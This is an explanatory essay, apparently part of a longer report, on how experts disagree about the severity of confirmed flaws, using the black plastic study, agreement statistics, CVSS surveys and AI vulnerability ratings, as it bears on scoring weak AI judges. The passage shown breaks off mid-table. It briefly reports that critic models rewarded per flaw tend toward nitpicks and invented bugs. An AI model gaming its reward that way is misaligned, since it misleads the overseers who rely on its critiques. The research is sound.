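# Expert disagreement about how serious a confirmed flaw is, and what an AI judge can be scored against

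## Why confirming a flaw does not settle how much it matters

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a weaker overseer, whether a person or a smaller model, can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. In much of this research, developers train a model by rewarding it for answers the overseer approves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with the more everyday case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In both cases, whoever judges the answer may know less than the model that produced it.

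In a common arrangement, one system writes an answer, a program or a paper, and a critic, either another model or a person, points out a flaw in it. A judge who knows less than either of them then decides what to do about the flaw. The judge is "weak" only by comparison, so a working programmer can be a weak judge of a better programmer's code. People who use this arrangement hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early study of criticism written by models, compares this idea to mathematical problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

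Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of this with a strong proposer, a critic free to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge whose verdict would serve as the reward. They used programming-contest problems and grid puzzles because a program can check the answers. The judge only had to label each answer correct or incorrect, which suits a puzzle with one right solution. But a scientific paper or a large program nearly always contains some flaw, so confirming one is not enough for the judge to reach a verdict.

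### An error that nobody disputes

Whether a flaw is real and how much it matters are separate questions, as a study of black plastic household goods by the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future shows. The study made news in 2024. The researchers estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of decaBDE, a flame retardant that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned in 2021. They compared this with the EPA's reference dose, which allows 7,000 nanograms a day for each kilogram a person weighs, but miscalculated the daily dose for a 60-kilogram person as 42,000 nanograms. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* explains that the correct figure is 420,000. The estimated exposure was therefore about 8% of the reference dose, rather than about 83% as the study implied.

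Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the flaw is real, and the paper has been corrected. The flaw changes the comparison with the EPA's dose by a factor of ten, but it doesn't change the exposure estimate or the finding that 17 of the 203 screened items contained high levels of flame retardants. Working out what the flaw affects means reading the paper with some care, but it is still mostly a matter of fact.

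People who accept that the study contains an error still differ on how much it matters. Megan Liu, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that the comparison was not among the key findings, and she and her co-authors wrote that the error "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". Joe Schwarcz of McGill University, who found the mistake, said that the risks were not enough to make him throw such utensils away, though he agreed that flame retardants should not be in them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren't so toxic after all* (2024). Andrew Turner, a biogeochemist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the products were less harmful by the EPA's standard than the study had stated, but that small amounts over a long time might still do harm.

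These people all agree about the multiplication error. It is peripheral if the study's point was that banned chemicals turn up in things that touch food. But for a reader deciding whether to throw out a spatula, the comparison with the safe dose was close to the whole point, and it was wrong by a factor of ten. Checking the arithmetic further would not resolve the disagreement over how much the error matters. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort named after the affair, tests language models' ability to find errors in scientific papers. It lists "How serious are those errors?" as a separate question from how many errors the models can detect.

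### What hangs on severity

Rejecting every paper with a confirmed mistake would mean rejecting most of the AI literature. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of them. Some of those flags were surely false, since people who examined 316 flags from a sample of 60 papers confirmed 263, but even a generous allowance for false alarms leaves most papers with a mistake. The checker also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one mistake marked this way. A decision to accept or reject a paper would have to depend on whether it has mistakes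 of this kind.

The order in which flaws are fixed also depends on their severity, and more so as flaws become easier to find. Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on a recent preprint, says that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors deliberately planted in medical manuscripts, compared with 27% for human reviewers in a 2008 study. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, and many of them may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Stopping there would have been a judgement about severity, and a sensible one for a reviewer with limited time. When a tool lists every error it finds, whoever receives the list has to make that judgement.

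A critic that earns a point for every confirmed flaw does best by reporting real but trivial ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), longer critiques tended to cover more of the problems in a piece of code but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. The contractors who compared critiques had instructions to prefer those that avoided nitpicking. Trying to reproduce a reported bug can expose an invented one, but it can't filter out nitpicks, which are true but not worth raising. A judge who can only confirm that a flaw exists therefore has no way to mark them down.

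### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

Severity here means how much a flaw matters, assuming it is real. Some recent rating schemes include this condition. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of only those they judged correct. The grading rules in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, likewise define severity as impact "assuming the bug is real" and separate it from confidence, so a grader may call a bug critical while being only moderately sure that it exists.

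Severity is easy to confuse with likelihood, risk and priority. Suppose that a hospital's dosing program returns ten times the right dose whenever someone types a patient's weight with a comma instead of a decimal point. The severity is high, since a patient could die. The likelihood is the chance that this happens, which depends on how staff enter weights. Risk combines the two, and it may be tiny in a hospital whose scales send the weight to the program automatically. Priority is the repair's place in the queue, and it also depends on things that have little to do with harm, such as how long the repair takes. A misspelt drug name on the login screen may well be fixed first because it takes only a minute to correct.

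Security specialists make the same distinctions. FIRST, which owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for scoring software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, uses the phrase "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk" in a section heading of its user guide. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a worst case that does not account for any particular system, and recommends adding information about threats and the user's environment before setting priorities.

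Two experts who rate the dosing bug differently may disagree about its severity, or one may be thinking of the worst case and the other of her own hospital. Readers can't distinguish these situations from a single column of ratings.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Research on expert disagreement leans on a small set of statistics, and the choice among them can reverse a conclusion. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Take two reviewers who each sort the same 100 confirmed flaws into "minor" and "serious" (the numbers are invented):

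| | Reviewer B: minor | Reviewer B: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: minor | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Reviewer A: serious | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two reviewers agreed on whether a flaw was serious in 90 of 100 cases, but in 89 of those, neither called it serious. At least one reviewer called the other 11 flaws serious, and both did so for only one of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with what the raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own totals but assigned the labels blindly:

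κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both reviewers in the table would call 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the flaws "minor" and 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 "serious", so chance agreement is 0.8872. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If the reviewers had agreed on 45 minor flaws and 45 serious ones and split on the other ten, five each way, percentage agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80.

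Real data show the same effect. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two annotators agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a bug report contained a summary, but their kappa was close to zero because nearly every report had one.

Kim and colleagues had raters judge criticisms that human reviewers had written. The raters agreed 84.7% of the time about correctness and 60.2% of the time about significance, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for correctness (0.12) than for significance (0.34). These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 83% for correctness and 40% for significance. The raters apparently accepted most criticisms as correct, which left them little room to do better than chance. Correctness in this study also required that the reviewer state the point clearly, so it is a looser standard than reproducing a bug. Still, the results make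 it unsafe to assume that confirming a flaw is always easier than judging how much it matters. Confirming an error in a multiplication is easy, but confirming an objection to an experimental design is probably much harder.

If nearly all the flaws in a set really are minor, and two experts can see that they are, kappa still treats most of their agreement as luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out this criticism, along with the objection that real raters do not always guess. It is sensible to look at kappa, the raw percentage and, where possible, the table itself.

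Bianchi and colleagues report 263 confirmed mistakes, of which the AI checker called 76 substantive and the human examiners called 86 substantive, with 62 in common. These counts give 85.6% agreement and a kappa of about 0.66, which is respectable, but the two sides agreed on only 62 of the 100 mistakes that at least one of them called substantive. The comparison is also between a model and people who were checking that model's output, so it does not measure how far two experts would agree with each other.

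Small samples also make estimates of agreement imprecise. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models rated the severity of 18 defects with a kappa of 0.46, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.008 to 0.811. That range is compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement.

Severity usually comes in ordered bands, and plain kappa ignores the order: it counts "low" against "high" as no worse than "low" against "medium". Weighted kappa charges more for wider gaps. With linear weights a gap of two bands costs twice as much as a gap of one, and with squared weights it costs four times as much. The statistic is then

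weighted κ = 1 − (average observed cost / average cost expected by chance)

Two raters might sort 90 flaws into low, medium and high, each using every band 30 times, and agree on 50 flaws. Plain kappa is then 0.33, regardless of how they disagree on the other 40. Linear weighted kappa is 0.50 if all 40 disagreements are between neighbouring bands, and 0 if they are all between low and high. A manager could tolerate disagreements between neighbouring bands but could do very little with ratings that differ between low and high. Weighted kappa distinguishes these cases, but its value depends on the weights, so a weighted kappa from one study is not comparable with a plain kappa from another.

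For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, differences between flaws contribute a variance of 3, differences in how strict the raters are contribute 0.5, and leftover noise contributes 1.5. The intraclass correlation is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 1.5), or 0.6. If the same raters score flaws that are more alike, so that differences between flaws contribute only 0.5, the figure drops to 0.2 even though the raters are no worse. Some versions of the measure leave out differences in strictness, because a rater who always scores two points high still puts the flaws in the right order. Those versions are suitable for ranking repairs, but not where a score above some threshold triggers an emergency.

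All these measures can describe agreement between raters, which compares different people's ratings of the same items, or within a rater, which compares one person's ratings of the same items on two occasions. The distinction helps explain why reviewers disagree. If a reviewer calls a flaw serious in March and minor in June without learning anything new in between, some of her disagreement with colleagues comes from her own inconsistency. If every reviewer gives the same ratings both times and they still differ from one another, they have stable but different standards, and asking them again won't change that.

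A model's severity ratings can also vary between runs. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) had GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, repeatedly rate usability problems from 0 to 4, and the weighted kappas between runs were near or above 0.6. A rating of 0 meant "no issue", so part of the apparent agreement about severity may be agreement about whether there was a problem.

### Agreement is not correctness

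In statistics, reliability is how closely ratings agree with one another, and validity is how well they measure what they are meant to measure. High reliability does not establish validity. Two checkers who both copied 42,000 from the black plastic study would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Experts with the same training can also share a blind spot that agreement statistics will not reveal.

Low reliability does limit validity, however, if each flaw has one right rating. When two raters differ, at least one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 40% of flaws, their error rates average at least 20%. A judge that was always right would then match the two raters, on average, at most 80% of the time. For the significance ratings in Kim and colleagues' study, that maximum is 80.1%. Worse, a judge that had learned to copy one rater's habits, including the mistakes, could score higher against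 that rater than a judge that was always right.

This is already a practical difficulty. *VeeReview* (2026), an automated instrument for classifying code changes proposed by AI agents and by people, fell short of the 80% agreement with human raters that its researchers had set as a target in advance. But the raters' agreement with one another had a kappa of only 0.154, far below the required 0.61, so the researchers could not attribute the mismatches to the instrument alone. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three human experts and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 60 code-review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise. The model matched one expert on 72% of the comments and the other two less often, so its score depends on whose labels are used as the answer key.

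The argument about the ceiling assumed that a right rating exists. There is plainly a right answer to the multiplication in the black plastic study. But Liu and Schwarcz each have a defensible view of how much that error matters, and it is not obvious that either is mistaken. A developer who wants to train or score a weak judge on severity still has to record some rating as correct, and it is unclear what that rating should be when experts disagree.

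## How security experts score the same vulnerability differently

If written rules could settle how much a flaw matters, we would expect to see it in software security, where specialists rate confirmed flaws every working day and many use the same rulebook. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and publicly known ones have identifiers called CVEs. Many CVE listings include a CVSS score. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, scoring should be "agnostic to the individual and their organization", so two competent people who score the same vulnerability should get about the same number.

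### How the base score works

A rater produces a CVSS 3.1 base score by answering eight questions, which FIRST calls metrics. Every answer except the one about Scope has a numerical weight.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
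| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for Low and High if Scope is changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness and service the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

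The three answers about damage combine into one number:

damage = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Scope then determines which formula turns the damage into an impact score:

impact = 6.42 × damage, if Scope is unchanged

impact = 7.52 × (damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (damage − 0.02)¹⁵, if Scope is changed

The other four answers give the ease of attack:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

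The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is changed, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

Cross-site scripting is a common flaw that lets an attacker run a script in the browser of someone who uses an affected website. Suppose that the attacker works over the internet, needs no account and meets no special obstacle, and that the script can read and alter a little data but can't take the site down. In CVSS shorthand this is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N with C:L/I:L/A:N. The damage comes to 1 − 0.78 × 0.78, or 0.39. That leaves User Interaction and Scope, and the four possible pairs of answers give these scores:

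| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No user interaction | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Changing only one of the two answers keeps the score in the medium band, but changing both raises it from 5.4 to 7.2, which is high. Two raters might therefore describe the attack in the same words and still put the flaw in different bands.

The constants in the formula come from expert opinion. Members of the CVSS SIG, the specialist group that maintains the system for FIRST, sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the firm Deloitte & Touche to fit a formula to their sorting. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) checked the fit. Twelve SIG experts compared 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run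 by the US standards agency NIST. The researchers merged the 12 rankings by a voting procedure, then found the closest set of scores consistent with the merged ranking. The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

The formula therefore reproduces its maintainers' pooled opinion well. But the voting hid the differences between the 12 experts, and they started from completed sets of answers. Someone scoring a new vulnerability has to choose the answers first.

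### Eight flaws and 196 raters

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how consistently people score vulnerabilities with CVSS. In the winter of 2020/21 they surveyed 196 CVSS users, about half of whom called themselves advanced or expert in version 3.1. They had first asked experienced users which CVSS questions caused arguments at work. Of the questions named, they focused on the three that depended least on knowing the particular software: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They also chose kinds of flaw for which these questions are troublesome. The results therefore probably overstate disagreement on an average vulnerability, though most participants said they often rated similar flaws.

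Each participant scored four of eight flaws, using a short written description of each. One group of 97 people scored two cross-site scripting flaws in Open edX, a platform for online courses. In the "reflected" flaw, the victim has to click a malicious link. In the "stored" flaw, the attacker leaves a malicious script on a page of the site, and it runs in the browser of anyone who opens that page.

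For the reflected cross-site scripting flaw, 73 of the 97 participants answered that user interaction was required. Only 57 said so for the stored flaw, which the paper reports as 58%. FIRST's published examples give "required" for stored cross-site scripting too, because the victim still has to visit the page. One participant wrote that people often debate the point and that he was "at the moment" in the "required" camp. Both sides understand how the attack works but disagree about whether opening a web page counts as user interaction.

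The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected if people picked options at random. A value of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers were as scattered as random picks. For User Interaction, the coefficient was 0.25 on the reflected flaw and 0.02 on the stored one.

Participants agreed no better on Scope. The researchers examined it on five of the flaws, and each time roughly 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed", with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. The answer key, which the researchers based on FIRST's examples, lists Scope as "changed" for both cross-site scripting flaws, so most participants were wrong about both. If FIRST's documents decide what is correct, which is open to argument,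 a majority vote would have mislabelled both flaws.

The answers depended on the flaw a little more than this suggests. In the researchers' full counts, published as *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, between 76% and 86% of people chose "unchanged" for each of the three flaws for which the paper doesn't analyse Scope. People could apparently tell that some flaws were less likely to cross a boundary, but they had little basis for choosing an answer on the harder cases.

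People also disagreed about Attack Vector. In one Adobe Acrobat flaw, a doctored PDF lets the attacker run code. Of the 99 people in the second group, 59 called this a local attack, as FIRST does, and 39 called it a network attack, since the PDF usually arrives by email or from a website. For a similar flaw in the Chrome browser, 70 chose "network", which is FIRST's answer there, and 29 chose "local". Finn's coefficient was 0.21 for Acrobat and 0.33 for Chrome.

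A third case shows how the choice of statistic can mislead. Some Android banking apps didn't check that they were talking to the real bank, so someone between the phone and the bank could impersonate the bank. For this flaw, 66 people chose "network" and 29 chose "adjacent", meaning that the attacker has to be on the same local network. The split is about as wide as for Chrome, yet Finn's coefficient is 0.75, because it treats the four options as equally spaced steps and "network" and "adjacent" are next to each other. The CVSS weights are not equally spaced. With the NVD's other answers for this flaw, "network" gives 7.4, "adjacent" 6.8 and "local" 6.7. Moving one step from "network" therefore lowers the score almost as much as moving two, and changes the rating from high to medium.

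### From disputed answers to different bands

The published counts also show which severity band each participant's answers produced. The last column of this table, calculated from those counts, is the chance that two randomly chosen participants' answers produced the same band.

| Flaw | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
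| Stored cross-site scripting | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| Database attack (SQL injection) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its version | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Google Chrome | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking apps | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Missing cookie protection | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

These figures are low for people applying the same rulebook to the same description. Most of the disagreement is between neighbouring severity bands, but some is wider. For example, 12 people rated stored cross-site scripting as critical, while four rated it as low or none.

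Disagreement about User Interaction and Scope can't by itself explain why about half of the participants rated the stored flaw high or critical. The NVD scores the flaw 5.4, and changing only those two answers gives scores from 4.6 to 6.4, all medium. The most likely reason is that participants disagreed about the damage, with 46 rating the loss of confidentiality high, 42 rating it low, and a similar split on integrity. Changing both answers from low to high raises the NVD's score from 5.4 to 8.7.

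Wunder and colleagues left the damage questions out of their analysis because the answers depend on how an organisation uses the software, and participants often complained that they lacked this information. Some disagreement would remain even with fuller descriptions. FIRST instructs raters to assume the reasonable worst case, but when the survey asked people how they usually rate damage, only 65 of the 196 chose that answer, while 121 said they consider a realistic scenario. As with the hospital dosing program, two raters may be scoring different situations.

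Some raters also start with the severity they consider right and choose answers that produce it. A server that reveals its version number does no damage by itself, and neither does a cookie that lacks one layer of protection, though both can make an attack easier. Under FIRST's rules, a flaw that does no damage should score zero, but only 9 of 97 and 7 of 99 participants scored them zero. One of the others said he got a low score by "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector". His final score may well have been sensible, but anyone who read his answers as a description of the flaw would wrongly conclude that the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

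Raters at work usually have more information than a survey description provides, and colleagues often help them. In the survey, 107 of the 196 respondents said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. Rybczynska (2024) reports that the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, often receives one score from the person who reported the vulnerability, another from the project and a third from its own security team. They discuss the scores until they agree. Scores produced this way are probably more consistent than the survey's. However, the final score doesn't show how far apart the raters were at the start.

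### The same people nine months later

Wunder and colleagues also checked whether participants rated consistently over time. Nine months after the main survey, 59 participants rated two flaws they had already rated, mixed in with two new ones. According to the abstract, 68% gave different severity ratings, which could suggest that a rater's second opinion differs from the first about two-thirds of the time.

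The 68% is the share of people who changed the severity band in at least one of their two repeat ratings. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 68% of people will change at least one of two. With four repeat ratings each, about 90% would change at least one, even though they were no less consistent. The 43% is therefore more useful for judging how far to trust a single severity label.

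It is still a high one. The changes went in both directions, with 27 ratings moving up and 24 moving down, so the raters had not simply become stricter. The following comparison sets each person's agreement with her own earlier rating beside the chance that two people in the main survey agreed:

| Flaw | Same person, nine months apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 59% | 36% |
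| Server reveals its version | 66% | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 56% | 50% |
| Missing cookie protection | 44% | 32% |

Raters agreed with their own earlier ratings only somewhat more often than with other raters' ratings. If each rater had a stable personal standard, the middle column would be close to 100%. Much of the disagreement between these raters therefore seems to come from each rater's own inconsistency, which averaging several ratings would reduce.

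Each figure in the middle column comes from only 27 or 32 people, so the gaps between the columns are rough. The bands also exaggerate some changes, since a move from 6.9 to 7.0 counts as much as one from 4.0 to 8.9. And the researchers chose stored cross-site scripting and Acrobat for the follow-up because participants had disagreed about them more than about the similar flaws in the main survey.

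### Whether experience helps

Wunder and colleagues found no sign that more experienced raters score more accurately. They compared each participant's answers on the disputed questions with their own key and looked for personal characteristics associated with better results. An extra year of using CVSS was associated with a gain of 0.013 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the official CVSS documents highly did no better either. Those who consulted the documents while scoring did better by 0.42 standard deviations, and those who correctly answered more questions about the documents' contents also did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents.

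This is weaker evidence against an effect of experience than it may seem. The answer key covered only five answers per person, so luck strongly affected individual results. The first group got 55% of its answers right on two-option questions, where guessing at random would get 50%. All the characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in results. A large effect of experience would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could easily have been missed.

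Luca Allodi and colleagues compared how students and security professionals score vulnerabilities. An early version of their study, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), describes an experiment with 35 computer science students who had no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security, and 19 security professionals. None had scored vulnerabilities with CVSS version 3 before. After the same introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to rate 30 vulnerabilities from short public descriptions, and the researchers compared their ratings with the CVSS SIG's.

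One of the vulnerabilities was in a Windows program for designing fax cover pages. The untrained student whose answers the researchers print as an example got all seven questions wrong and reported being confident. The security student and the professional each got one wrong. If Scope is unchanged, the untrained student's answers give a score of 5.0 (medium), while the SIG's give 7.8 (high). The other two participants' answers also score high.

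Security knowledge helped overall, whether it came from study or work, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. Allodi and colleagues concluded that a person's mix of skills, including knowledge of the affected system, mattered more than years of experience. Wunder and colleagues cite the 2020 version of that study as finding that accuracy rises with years of work, but their own survey did not confirm this. All the participants in their survey already used CVSS, so it can't show how much a complete beginner would gain from training. These studies suggest that security knowledge is worth paying for when hiring people to label severity, but that it may not be worth paying more for an extra ten years of experience.

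Allodi and colleagues left out Scope, so the experiment had seven questions instead of eight. Wunder and colleagues quote their reason, which was that members of the SIG were still debating the metric and that it was hard to identify correctly "even by CVSS's own designers". Including Scope would have meant marking students against an answer the experts had not agreed on.

An earlier study, published by Hannes Holm and Khalid Khan Afridi in 2015, covered many more vulnerabilities. In it, 384 people rated vulnerabilities from the NVD using version 2 of CVSS, an older set of rules. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. The study treated the NVD's score as correct, so the 38% includes any cases in which the participant was right and the NVD was wrong.

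### Version 4.0

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023, and two of its changes address the questions that gave Wunder's participants trouble. It removes the Scope metric, and raters now describe damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems separately. It also splits the "required" answer for User Interaction into "passive" and "active", which gives raters a middle option for a victim who merely opens a page. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists a new metric for attack requirements.

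These changes might help, but experts can also disagree about each extra question. The changes also leave most of the confusion about the worst case unresolved, since the base score in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) still assumes a worst case.

Whether raters agree more under CVSS version 4.0 than under 3.1 remains an open question. Wunder's research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) set out to answer it, and invited people who were assessing vulnerabilities to take FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024) until early June 2024. But in July 2026 the group's results page, *Consistency of CVSS*, still covered only version 3.1. At a security conference, Monen and Chisan (2025), in *Ask Not Whether CVSSv3.1 and v4 Scores are Inconsistent*, discussed mismatches between the scores that the two versions give, which is a separate problem because even perfectly consistent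 raters could get different numbers from different formulas.

### When NIST and the vendor both score the flaw

Companies use NVD scores to decide which vulnerabilities to repair first, so these scores have consequences that survey answers don't. For years, many vulnerabilities in the NVD had two scores, one from NIST's analysts and one from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). A CNA is an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers, and is often the maker of the affected software.

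NIST publishes reports that compare the two sets of answers metric by metric. It also assigns each CNA one of three levels, based on the percentage of the CNA's answers that match NIST's: "Reference" below 70%, "Contributor" from 70% to 94.9%, and "Provider" at 95% or above. HCL Software matched 66.3% of NIST's answers in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 11/22/2025* (2025). The code-hosting company GitHub matched 85.0% in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/25/2025* (2025). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, matched 93.8% in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ENISA as of 04/08/2026* (2026), which covers only six vulnerabilities.

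Two organisations can agree on most answers and still rate a vulnerability's severity differently, because a single different answer can change the score. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026) covers ten vulnerabilities from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws. NIST and HackerOne agreed on 64 of 80 answers (80%), but they differed on at least one of the eight answers for every vulnerability. The formula turns their answers into different severity bands for seven of the ten, and NIST's band is higher in six of those seven. For CVE-2025-55125, HackerOne's answers give a score of 7.8, which is high, and NIST's give 9.8, which is critical. The exception is CVE-2025-24286, where HackerOne's answers give 7.2 and NIST's give 4.9.

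Even at the "Provider" threshold, where 95% of answers match, about a third of vulnerabilities will have at least one disputed answer if the mismatches fall at random. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement. NIST answered "network" for nine of HackerOne's ten vulnerabilities, so a CNA that always gave that answer would match NIST on Attack Vector for those nine.

The disputes in the HackerOne report differ from those in the survey. NIST and HackerOne never disagreed about User Interaction and disagreed only once about Scope, but they disagreed six times about Attack Complexity. Each time, HackerOne had rated the attack as complex, and NIST's analyst had found no mention of conditions that would make it so. Of the 16 mismatches in the report, 13 have a reason of this sort, such as "No limiting factors for integrity listed". NIST's analysts apparently chose the more severe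 answer when the available description gave them no reason for a milder one. HackerOne may have known of an obstacle that it didn't describe, or it may have been too lenient. The scores alone don't show which, but a fuller description might. In that respect, these disputes are easier to resolve than an argument about whether opening a page counts as user interaction.

Official scorers still disagree about scope. In the GitHub report, NIST rejected a scope change that GitHub had recorded for CVE-2023-36479, because it was unclear that the attack crossed a security boundary. For CVE-2022-27562, NIST identified a boundary crossing where HCL Software had recorded none.

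In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely adding its own score when a CNA has already supplied one. In *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth*, NIST (2026) explained that it made the change because submissions of new vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than the year before. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but were still falling behind. NIST now prioritizes vulnerabilities that could do widespread damage, and users can email NIST to request a separate score for a particular one.

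Dropping the second score saves largely duplicated work, but it also removes a routine check by someone with no product to protect. When NIST does still add a score, it will often be because someone asked for one, and people are more likely to ask when they doubt the first score. Those cases therefore won't show how often CNAs and NIST would disagree in general. The NVD will also contain more vulnerabilities with only one score, and its records won't show which of them a second scorer would have put in a different severity band.

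## When an AI system, an outside firm and a maintainer rate the same vulnerability

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, uses to look for security flaws, found a vulnerability in the storage software MinIO and rated it critical. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. An attacker must already have a credential with root access to the server cluster, and can then only read data, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

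Anthropic records up to three severity ratings for each flaw it reports, so a model's ratings can be compared with those of the people who checked its work and those of the software's maintainers.

### Three ratings for one finding

Anthropic's models search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a public dashboard. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Six outside firms check some of these. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who decide whether and when to fix it. By the same date the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

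Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the three ratings. Claude assigns the first when it analyses a finding, before any outside review. An outside firm assigns the second during triage, the checking step described above. The maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, so many findings have no maintainer rating.

All three assessors use the bands low, medium, high and critical, but Anthropic defines severity only as the assessor's "rating of impact". It doesn't publish any CVSS answers behind the ratings, so readers can't trace a disagreement to a particular question, as they could with NIST and HackerOne. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a June 2026 analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity objected that the assessors might not be using the same method.

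### What the 88% agreement contains

The dashboard includes a matrix that compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The totals here are added:

| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
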